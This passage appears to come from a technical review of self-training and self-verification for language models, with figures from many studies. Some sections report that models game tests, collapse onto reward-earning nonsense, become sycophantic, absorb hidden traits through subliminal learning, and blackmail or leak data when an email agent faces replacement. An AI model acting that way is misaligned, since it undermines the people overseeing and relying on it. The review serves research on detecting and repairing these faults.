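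The positives can also come from the model itself. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B wrote its own training problems about ethical dilemmas. It answered them with a document describing good conduct in its prompt, and was then trained on the best answers with the document removed from the prompt. On a test in which an email agent faces replacement and can resort to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die, SFT alone cut the rate of unethical actions from 79.1% to 3.8%.

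The most likely explanation for Kolář's failure is that the harmful training never stopped. In the other studies, no harmful training ran alongside SFT on good answers. This made a large difference in Epifano's results, where the same 1,712 corrections lowered the misalignment rate to 19.5% when mixed in with the remaining bad examples, and to 2.4% when the model was trained on them afterwards.

The starting point may matter too. Kolář's model scored 85 with no protection, so most of its answers were presumably acceptable. SFT on more acceptable answers would then change little, whereas DPO lowers the probability of the bad answers used as negatives. Kolář similarly hypothesises that misaligned behaviour occupies a small region that is easy to avoid once detected. The studies also differ in model size and amount of data, and no experiment has separated these factors.

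The best direct comparison of the two losses is by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They used six fine-tuning methods to make models answer unsafe questions, then tried to restore the models' safety with each of the same six. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO usually restored the most safety, but it also did the most damage to general ability. It did not restore the most safety in models misaligned by LoRA, a common form of SFT that trains a small set of added weights, or by LoRA's compressed variant. Those exceptions matter because SFT causes most accidental damage.

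A team that can stop the harmful training should therefore begin with SFT on correct answers from the affected field. DPO with the model's remaining bad answers as negatives is a reasonable second stage. If the harmful examples have to stay in the data, there is a stronger case for using negatives from the start, but the evidence for this is mainly one small experiment by Kolář.

### When the affected model is the verifier

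Kolář used a frozen copy of the model as the judge, and in the main experiment that copy was made before the harmful training. A team repairing a model that someone else damaged may not have a copy from before the damage, and may be tempted to use the damaged model as its own judge.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in more than 600 runs. They gave models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then trained them without outside labels. In most methods, the model generated the training answers and chose, revised or scored them. For example, it might write three answers and keep the one it gave the highest average probability. As a control, they trained some models on a single answer per prompt, with no selection.

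| Fault | Runs that improved, all methods | Average change in fault rate, self-labelled answers | Average change, no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 points | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | 50% | −0.3 points | – |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 25% | +4.2 points | −0.7 points |

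The control covered fewer models, so its column is only roughly comparable, but it suggests that most of the reduction in reward hacking came from further training on the model's own answers, and that self-selection made sycophancy worse. Emergent misalignment often fell, but only slightly, and far less than it did with correct answers in Epifano's experiments.

Africa and Mani prove when selection makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s shows the fault. If the model keeps the highest-scoring of k answers, the chance that the kept answer is faulty is

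$$P(\text{faulty}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta\!\left(\max(s_1,\dots,s_k)\right)\right]$$

Keeping the highest-scoring of k answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and a larger k strengthens this effect. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to have the fault, selection makes it rarer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and it keeps the highest-scoring of three. Then 94% of the kept answers are sycophantic if it always scores sycophantic answers above the others, and 22% are if it always scores them below.

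η was nearly flat for most of the methods and faults tested, so this theorem doesn't explain most of the observed changes. It does suggest an easy check before training, which is to grade a sample of outputs for the fault and see whether those that pass verification contain more of it than those that fail.

They suggest that what happens to a fault depends on how consistent it is. A sycophantic model agrees and praises in much the same way each time, whereas reward hacking takes many forms, which training can disrupt more easily.

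Selecting answers with a separate reward model also reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. Replacing some of the damaged model's answers with ones from the original, undamaged model of the same size helped with reward hacking. Using answers from a much larger model made the repair less effective. Earlier instruction training also protected against sycophancy, which rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones.

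The repaired model needs testing for faults other than the one being repaired, whichever judge is used. In 489 of 494 runs, self-labelled training increased the model's compliance with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Self-verification that did help

The SIGMA experiments are a more encouraging case of a model checking its own work. The model wrote each training problem and a list of criteria for a good answer. It then checked that its sample answers fitted the criteria, that the criteria fitted the document on good conduct, and that the problem was hard enough that at least one of its own attempts failed. If a check failed, the model revised the problem and tried again.

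To test the value of this step, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train on the first drafts instead. The average rate of unethical actions on the email test was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% with the checks. Blackmail accounted for the whole increase, rising from 26.7% to 61.0%. Leaks stayed at zero, and the rate in the third scenario stayed almost at zero. A measure of power-seeking also got worse, from 28.9% to 35.5%. Compliance with harmful requests and truthfulness under pressure barely changed.

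This comparison removed both revision and verification, so it can't show which of them helped. The difficulty check may have produced much of the improvement just by discarding easy problems.

The model initially acted unethically in 79.1% of the scenarios, but its judgments were good enough to train on. It had not gone through harmful fine-tuning, and it judged answers against written criteria instead of its own general preference. Self-verification can plausibly repair a model that breaks rules under pressure but can still identify the violations. It is much less promising when the bad data has also changed which answers the model rates as good.

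### Faults that a content filter cannot see

Even a perfect content filter can miss a fault. In *subliminal learning*, which researchers described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs although nothing in them mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a "teacher" model that is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Misalignment can spread in the same way, and a filter can't detect it by reading the numbers.

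The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model, which is normally true in self-training. Restarting every round from the original model, as STaR does, may not remove damage from earlier rounds. If a damaged model wrote the samples, training on them could carry the damage back into the clean model, even if every sample passes the check.

How often this would happen is uncertain. Africa and Mani got subliminal learning to work in fewer than 20% of 25 attempts, and the LoRA paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA. But Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token, and that the transfer was stronger than with SFT. A damaged model is therefore risky to use in any method that relies on token-by-token scores, whatever the text looks like.

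Checking a suspect batch of data by training on it alone can also miss the problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

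They suggest that contrast is the cause. In the first set, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing links the trait to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without the trait, so the name is left as the explanation. They found a similar effect with reward hacking. After training on reward-hacking examples with a prompt that openly asked the model to satisfy the grading script, the model's misalignment rate under that prompt was 6.7%. When the examples were part of a mixture that was 80% clean, the rate was 15.7%. An audit should therefore train a test model on the full mixture and try prompts that contain features specific to the suspect part.

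Training on correct answers can also teach harmful behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post, Azarbal and two co-authors sampled solutions to programming problems under a prompt that encouraged gaming the tests. They removed every solution that gamed the tests and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The model became more likely to game tests, even on problems of the same kind as those in training.

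The reasoning accompanying the solutions probably explains part of this. The model mentioned a test case in half of the traces and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, although the final code was honest. As with lucky guesses, SFT reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Judging the reasoning too would catch the explicit cases, but most of the traces looked harmless.

The prompt used for sampling influences the trained model even when the training data leaves it out. SIGMA and *Emergent Alignment* use this effect to improve behaviour. They generate positives under instructions to behave ethically, then remove those instructions for training. A team that samples under a prompt such as "pass the tests at any cost" risks teaching the model harmful behaviour, however strict its verifier is.

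## Why gains shrink over repeated rounds

In most experiments, the first round of self-training brings the largest gain. Pang and colleagues' model gained 17.5 points on GSM8K in its first round and 8.5 in the next three combined. A team needs to know what is limiting the model before running another round, because a better verifier, different sampling and harder problems each address a different limitation.

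### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by comparing a model's answers before and after a verifier has filtered them. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and û_g(x, y) the score that verifier g gives to answer y on prompt x. A function w turns each score into a weight, which for a pass-or-fail check is 1 or 0. The reweighted model and the gap are:

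$$f_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big), \qquad \mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

If a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same model. Suppose it writes five solutions to the clips problem, three of them right, and accepts three, two of them right. Filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 points. One round improves the model by at least the gap, minus whatever it loses in imitating the filtered answers. A team with some labelled problems can therefore estimate a round's gain before training.

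For a pass-or-fail check on one prompt, the gap follows from the precision formula. If the model is right with probability q, and the check passes right answers at rate φ and wrong ones at rate ψ, then

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{q(1-q)(\varphi-\psi)}{q\varphi+(1-q)\psi}$$

A round of training gains nothing if the model is always right, if it is never right, or if the check can't tell right from wrong. Repeated training tends to push prompts towards these conditions. The model comes to solve easy problems nearly every time, hard problems yield no verified outputs to train on, and the wrong answers that remain are the ones the check accepts. The theory of biased verifiers also predicts that progress will stop at that last point. Gains shrink even if the check stays equally good. For example, suppose the check accepts 90% of right answers (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), and the model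 imitates the accepted answers perfectly. A model that starts at 40% accuracy then gains 27 percentage points in the first round, 19 in the second and 9 in the third.

A model at 99% can gain only one more point, so Song and colleagues also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gap on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score.

### Effects of model size, task and number of rounds

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from seven families of base models, which had no instruction training, and had each model judge its own answers. The weakest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had a gap of zero or less on maths with nearly every judging method. In larger models that reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend.

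When Qwen-2 72B verified GSM8K answers, the gap was 24.9 points for the 0.5B model's answers, 11.5 for the 7B model's and 2.4 for its own. Better generators make mistakes that are harder to catch, so a self-trained model needs to improve as a verifier just to keep the same gap.

How much a model gains from checking its own answers depends on the task as well as the model. On trivia questions the gain stayed below one point at every model size, probably because recognizing the right fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved only 8.8% but gained 17.0 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. These smaller models could not reliably check a sudoku, which a short script can do perfectly, so it is better to use a script wherever the task allows.

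On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the 7B model judged answers without reasoning first, the gap closed after one round. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models gained more than the gap predicted because training also taught them the required answer format, an improvement unrelated to verification.

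Different checks agreed only weakly, and keeping only the answers that passed several checks usually widened the gap. Adding a different kind of check is therefore worth trying when more rounds stop helping.

### A model of the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. They measure the model as a solver by its uncertainty, U_s, which is the average negative log-probability of an answer it samples. They measure it as a verifier by U_v, the same quantity for the answer it selects from 16 samples. To select an answer, the model discards those it scores poorly and takes the one with the highest probability per token. Lower values are better, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. Over t epochs of training,

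$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG-b)$$

Here α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b set how strongly the gap drives both. The solver improves faster (α > β), so it catches up and the gap closes. Subtracting the equations and solving gives

$$G(t) = \Big(G_0-\tfrac{b}{k}\Big)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}+\tfrac{b}{k}, \qquad U_s(\infty) = U_s(0)-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\Big(G_0-\tfrac{b}{k}\Big)$$

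The gap decays exponentially to a floor of b/k, which need not be zero, so each epoch brings a fixed fraction of the remaining improvement. For one model with a billion parameters, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per epoch, which means that one epoch closes 22% of the distance to the floor and ten epochs close 91%. For a given starting solver, a larger initial gap leads to a better final model.

The exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variance in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty across ten epochs on maths problems, and they also closely fit the results for three other small models. But this is weak evidence for the mechanism, because Sun and colleagues assumed the equations instead of deriving them, and an exponential whose starting value, rate and limit can all be adjusted will fit most curves that level off smoothly.

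The more practical use is forecasting. They suggest fitting the curve to the first few epochs to decide how long to train. The curve would forecast uncertainty, though, not accuracy. The two were closely related in most runs, but for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, uncertainty did not predict accuracy.

The equations also predict that a fixed amount of outside help is equally useful whenever it is given. When the researchers replaced some selected answers with answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3, early, even and late schedules led to final scores within about two points of one another. The help added 1.2 and 3.4 points on MATH for two models. On GSM8K, it added almost nothing for one of them and lowered the other's score.

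They also measured pass@k before and after training. It rose at small k and fell slightly at large k, although they show this only in a chart. They suggest the model's answers had become less varied, so the verifier had fewer distinct answers to choose from.

### Four runs with an exact verifier

A model that checks its own outputs may stop improving because it judges them poorly. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) rules this out by using a verifier that makes no mistakes. The task is to write a short program that transforms strings, such as names or dates, given two input-output examples. An interpreter then runs the program on further hidden examples.

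The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B already fine-tuned to write such programs. Strozzi sampled its programs on new tasks, trained it on the ones that worked, and repeated this once. The training was SFT, with no preference pairs. The gains in the table are averages over four runs of the whole procedure with different random seeds, and the pass@k scores come from one of those runs.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
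|---|---|---|
| Gain in pass@8, round 1 | +7.2 | +5.1 |
| Gain in pass@8, round 2 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| pass@8, before and after both rounds | 46.0 → 53.0 | 38.0 → 46.0 |
| pass@64, before and after both rounds | 68.0 → 61.5 | 57.5 → 52.5 |

The slowdown on easy tasks is clear, and in one run performance on them fell in the second round. The slowdown is less certain on hard tasks. In the run with published counts, the model solved eight more of the 200 hard tasks after each round. Two rounds are also too few to establish a trend.

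The reversal between pass@8 and pass@64 is better supported, since the starting model was ahead at 64 samples in all four runs and on both sets of tasks. Training had made some solutions common and others rarer, so on easy tasks, drawing 64 samples instead of 8 solved another 22% of tasks for the starting model but only 8.5% for the trained one.

This did not show in the training data. The diversity of the accepted data did not collapse, as the average number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1. But data diversity is different from the range of problems the model can solve, which only pass@k at large k on held-out problems measures.

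Strozzi also trained a critic to choose among programs that fitted the two visible examples. The critic raised the share of solved tasks by 9.1 points over a simple choice, and the whole gain came from tasks where the candidates behaved differently on the hidden examples. Such disagreements became rarer as the generator improved, so the critic could help on fewer tasks.

### Pairs built from the model's own verdicts

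*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* examines how much worse a model does when it uses its own verdicts instead of exact ones. Its main test uses logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who is lying. The models were trained with DPO on puzzles with two or three people, then tested on puzzles with up to eight.

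The simplest variant builds pairs from repeated verdicts, using the thresholds described earlier. In the revision variant, the model criticizes and rewrites a rejected answer until the model accepts the result. The last two versions form the pair. The table shows average accuracy across all puzzle sizes after one round.

| Gemma 3 model | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Exact verdicts |
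|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The difference between 53.6% and the 12B model's 52.8% is small enough that it could be chance. But the run with exact verdicts apparently did not use revision, so the comparison may understate what exact verdicts can do. Revision is risky for weaker models. When the 4B model revised 100 answers once, it corrected 27 wrong ones and spoiled 12 right ones.

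Some of the gain carried over to harder puzzles. With revision, the 12B model improved by 7.1 points on puzzles with two or three people, 6.8 on those with four or five, and 3.1 on those with six to eight. Gains were smaller on ordinary maths. After training on self-judged answers to general reasoning problems, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, 2.9 on word problems with tables, and none on GSM8K.

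Further rounds on the puzzles raised the 4B model's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%. The last figure is the best of four settings for how strongly the verdicts had to agree, and the other three scored below the second round's 43.3%. When the researchers switched to exact verdicts for the second round, accuracy reached 53.2%, and when they switched for the third, it reached 52.6%. The model could still learn a lot from these puzzles, so its own verdicts were limiting its gains.

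Those verdicts became more accurate after one round. In a sample of 100 answers, the 4B model originally accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. After the round, it accepted 31 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. But it still rejected 38% of the right answers. At those rates, on puzzles the model solves 71% of the time, more than half of the answers it rejects would be correct, and DPO uses rejected answers as negatives. When a model judges itself, checking a sample of the negatives by hand is as important as checking the positives.

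### Narrowing towards easy problems

Even an exact verifier can accept only answers that the model samples. If the model attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves 95% of the time yields 7.6 right answers on average, and a problem it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on all the right answers then gives the easier problem 19 times the weight of the harder one. If training moves the solve rates to 99% and 2%, the ratio rises to about 50 in the next round. Preference pairs avoid part of this imbalance, because a problem the model always solves has no wrong answer to use in a pair. The hardest problems still drop out when none of the sampled answers are right.

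Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that models' accepted maths solutions covered fewer difficult problems, were shorter and used more predictable wording than those in the original training set. With one or two samples per problem, three of four models ended up worse than after SFT on human solutions. More samples helped, but progress stopped after the third iteration.

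The proposed remedy is to give the model hints when resampling any problem it solves less than half the time. The hint can be the final answer, a full reference solution, the first steps of that solution, or a stronger model's comments on a failed attempt. The table gives results for Llama3-8B, averaged over three tests from the same datasets as the training problems.

| Method | Samples drawn | Training problems solved | Test average |
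|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | – | – | 37.3 |
| 8 samples per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9 |
| Up to 128 samples for hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6 |
| Final answer as hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7 |
| Full solution as hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 |
| Comments from Llama3-70B | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3 |
| First steps as hint | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6 |

Hints did better than brute force while using about a quarter as many samples. Solving more training problems was not enough to make a hint better, since the model solved fewer with the best hint than with any of the other three. One likely reason the best hint worked better is that the model still had to finish the solution itself, whereas it tended to skip steps when it had a full solution to copy. All four hints draw on reference solutions, so the method brings in outside information, and a team with only a verifier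 cannot use it.

A less demanding precaution is to cap the number of accepted solutions per problem, as *Self-Verified Distillation* did. Another is to move to harder problems as the model improves. In the logic puzzles, one round of training on puzzles with two or three people followed by a second on puzzles with four or five gave 44.8%, compared with 43.3% for two rounds on the small puzzles alone and 41.1% for one round on all sizes mixed. The harder puzzles themselves therefore added perhaps 1.5 points over a second round on small ones, which is within the noise.

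### Does training only sharpen the model?

Many researchers suspect that self-training only makes a model reliably give answers it could already give occasionally. Sun and colleagues trace this idea, called *sharpening*, to Huang and colleagues, who argued that verification concentrates a model's probability on its own high-quality answers. Sharpening may be enough for a product that gives one answer per question, but it is more of a concern over repeated rounds, because a problem that the model no longer solves in any sample can't contribute a positive example to the next round.

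A verifier multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. With an exact check, repeated rounds approach the original model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Finite sampling limits gains further, because a correct answer that never appears in the samples gets no reinforcement while others do.

This can produce the reversal that Strozzi found. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves five of them 50% of the time and the other five 0.1% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 25%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to about 53%.

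Measurements mostly agree with the sharpening view, but some show a loss of range and others show no change. Song et al. and Sun et al. both found that pass@k fell at large k. Strozzi cites work by Yue et al. that found the same effect after online reinforcement learning, across several model families and types of task. In the logic puzzles, however, three rounds raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1% while pass@32 stayed at about 78%, so sharpening can happen without a measurable loss of range.

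Taken literally, the argument that training only sharpens existing abilities proves little, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and so in a sense could already produce any answer. Raising a problem's success rate from one in a million to one in ten is technically sharpening, but in practice it gives the model a new ability. Because the weights are shared, training on one problem can also raise the success rate on another that the model never solved during sampling. A more useful test is whether the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve in any practical number of attempts.

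Supporters of prolonged training say that it gives models new abilities. According to Strozzi, a method called ProRL ran online reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on varied tasks, limiting the model's drift from a reference model and periodically resetting that reference. Pass@k rose at every k, and the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. Strozzi objects that a model can fail every attempt because it was given too few. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. In Strozzi's own experiment, some types of task with no successes among three to five examples had success rates of 5% to 38% in larger samples. That is a reason to require more attempts before calling an ability new, but it doesn't explain why pass@k rose at every k. Strozzi accepts that longer training with more exploration may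 behave differently from a few rounds of SFT.

Two results from earlier sections are also evidence against a general rule. Training only on failures raised Qwen3-4B's pass@512 on programming problems, but this was measured on the problems used in training. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues' very small models learned to add numbers far longer than the 10-digit ones they started with. Addition repeats one procedure, though, so this result may not extend to less regular tasks.

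Another approach is to tell the model more than whether its answer is correct. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a verifier that writes feedback on failed maths solutions. A copy of the model wrote feedback with access to a reference solution, and the verifier learned to match that feedback without seeing the reference. They then used online reinforcement learning to train the generator to answer, read the feedback and revise, rewarding it for a correct final answer.

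The generator had already been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning until further training brought no improvement. Training with feedback then raised its first-attempt accuracy without a verifier from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems. On the hardest ones, which the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%.

Written feedback seems to provide useful information that a verdict lacks. Adding the untrained model's comments to perfect verdicts improved revised answers to the hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. But most of the improvement in first attempts came from practising revision, not from the trained verifier. Across both sets of problems, training with feedback from the generator itself, with no reference solutions, raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the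 trained verifier.

These results show that a model can plateau under one kind of training before reaching its limit. They don't settle the sharpening dispute, because Wu and Raghunathan measured pass@k over successive revisions and did not compare the original and trained generators at large k. The original model may also solve a problem once in a hundred attempts even if 32 attempts at it failed.

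## Overfitting, false gains and when to stop

Another round of training may add little and waste computing time, or it may make the model worse. Three failures explain most misleading results, and each leaves a different pattern. The model can overfit, getting better at the training problems but not at new ones. It can learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the task. Or noise can make an unchanged model look better.

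| Failure | Verifier's pass rate on training problems | Verifier's pass rate on new problems | True accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Level or falling | Level or falling |
| Satisfying the verifier | Rises | Rises | Level or falling |
| Noise | Rises or falls | Rises | Rises, but not in a repeat run |

Overfitting and satisfying the verifier look the same to a team that watches only the training problems.

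### Overfitting to the training problems

Singh and colleagues trained on 7,500 MATH problems and 2,342 introductory coding problems from APPS. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round. On the MATH test problems, the larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round, and extra rounds also hurt accuracy on HumanEval, 164 programming problems from the Codex paper. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

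A single round on MATH with three times as many samples per problem gave 40.3%, 1.6 points less than three rounds. Repeated rounds may therefore do something that extra samples don't, but the gap could also be chance, because with 5,000 test problems the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about one point. Restarting each round from the original model had a clearer benefit. It gave about the same score on APPS as continuing from the previous round's model, and a much better one on HumanEval.

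Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, ran a longer test with online reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data with eight attempts per problem. For the first five passes, accuracy rose on both the training problems and the held-out MATH-500. Over the last 15, training accuracy rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder tests, pass@1 barely changed over those 15 passes (37.3% to 37.7%), and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

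Their explanation starts from the formula for one problem with success rate p, where pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate p is about 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 to fourteen decimal places. If that estimate is right, more training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. However, eight attempts give only a rough estimate of p. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so it still has room to improve.

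The experiments support the general idea, though. When Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. With ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A falling pass@256 is therefore a good reason to stop training, but it does not show that the model learned nothing new.

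The training reward can also help a team decide when to stop. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight problems and noted the step at which the reward came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point after 302 steps, with a gain of 29.7 points on MATH-500, and later gained at most another 1.5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached it after 55 steps, with a gain of 10.8 points, and its best later checkpoint scored 1.9 points lower. There were exceptions, including a Llama model that gained another 7.1 points on one puzzle test after its reward levelled off.

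A rising reward is much less informative. In the same study, a Llama model's reward rose at a similar pace whether the training answers were all correct or 90% of them were wrong. Rahman and colleagues read this as a sign that the model was fitting the noise.

### Training on majority answers

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for matching the majority vote among its own answers. The model can then get full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

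In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and gave a reward of 1 to each solution that matched the majority answer. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on held-out tests at first rose about as fast as in a run that used the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly twice its starting value, then collapsed, while the run with true answers kept improving. By step 1,200 the model answered every problem with some incoherent text and the number 1, which earned the full reward because its solutions all agreed. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

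The reward jumped at the moment accuracy fell, and so did the model's divergence from the original. A sudden improvement in the training signal is thus a reason to check the model. Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Early stopping needs a few true answers. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so this small set was enough.
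- Fixed labels come from a vote by the original model before training. A constant answer then earns little, because it rarely matches the stored label. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy.
- Easier problems delay the collapse. Training on the third of DAPO where the original model agreed with itself most often showed no collapse in three passes, and matched the run that used true answers on the whole set. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to gain by cheating.

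Fixed labels seem the best choice for a team with no answer key, since they remove the loophole instead of delaying its effects. Offline self-training gets part of this protection automatically because the labels can't change within a round, but taking a new vote with each new model would gradually remove it. Fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes losses on some problems to repeated training on wrong majority answers.

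Models used as judges can be fooled too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with rewards based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the reasoning became formulaic. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this. Stopping training early also avoided the drop in accuracy, but the evaluator remained just as easy to fool.

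The cause of a collapse can be hard to identify. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose training score reached about 0.50 while held-out accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. When the outputs later exceeded the length limit, the team doubled it. The collapse came back, and the team concluded that the reward was at fault.

The training signal does not always show that a model is getting worse, either. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on majority answers with online reinforcement learning, and all three runs ended in endless repetition. In one run, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds, while the model's accuracy on a hard exam fell from 29.5% to 9.0% and 96% of its answers reached the length limit. The majority answers did not show the damage because the model had written them before the update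 that caused it. A team therefore has to test each new checkpoint directly.

### When a verifier fails on a second task

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* tests whether a verifier that has worked on one task can be trusted on another. It makes DPO pairs from the best and worst of four answers, as scored by a Gemini model. On MathVista, a set of maths questions with images, Qwen3-VL-4B gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on 300 held-out ones. The study then applied the same recipe to MMMU, a set of questions with images that covers many academic subjects. The table shows average changes across three models and two Gemini verifiers.

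| What decided the order of the pairs | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Verifier, confident positives only | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| True answers | +6.7 | +0.8 |

The paper calls the first row "silent negative transfer", because training looks successful while the model gets worse on new questions. It is uncertain whether the model really got worse, because the held-out set has only 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging six runs on the same questions doesn't remove that error. There is stronger evidence that the training gains failed to carry over to new questions. The same thing happened on a third dataset, ScienceQA, where the score rose 5.1 points on the training questions and fell 1.2 on 300 new ones.

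Even training with true answers added only 0.8 points on new MMMU questions, so most of the missing improvement was due to overfitting. The verifier's mistakes accounted for roughly another two points.

The study separates these two causes by comparing directions in the space of model weights. Let F be the cosine of the angle between the update that the verifier produces and the update that correct labels would produce on the training questions. Let T be the cosine of the angle between that correct update and the one that would most help on new questions. The verifier's update is certain to help on new questions, at least for a small step, if

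$$\arccos F + \arccos T < 90^\circ$$

On MathVista the angles were about 41° and 39°, which meets the condition. In one MMMU configuration they were 68° and 72°, so the guarantee did not apply, and the measured update pointed slightly the wrong way, with a cosine of −0.13. Computing these angles requires true answers, so the method is a diagnostic for a labelled sample.

The remedy in the second row is to keep a pair only if the verifier gives its positive a score of at least 0.9. In one configuration, this raised the share of correct positives from 41% to 64% and cut the share of pairs in the wrong order from 12.0% to 4.6%. Held-out accuracy was higher than with unfiltered pairs in all six configurations. Selecting pairs by the gap between the two scores did not work. The share of correct positives fell slightly as the required gap widened, since a pair can have a wide gap just because its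 negative is very poor.

### How large chance differences are

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

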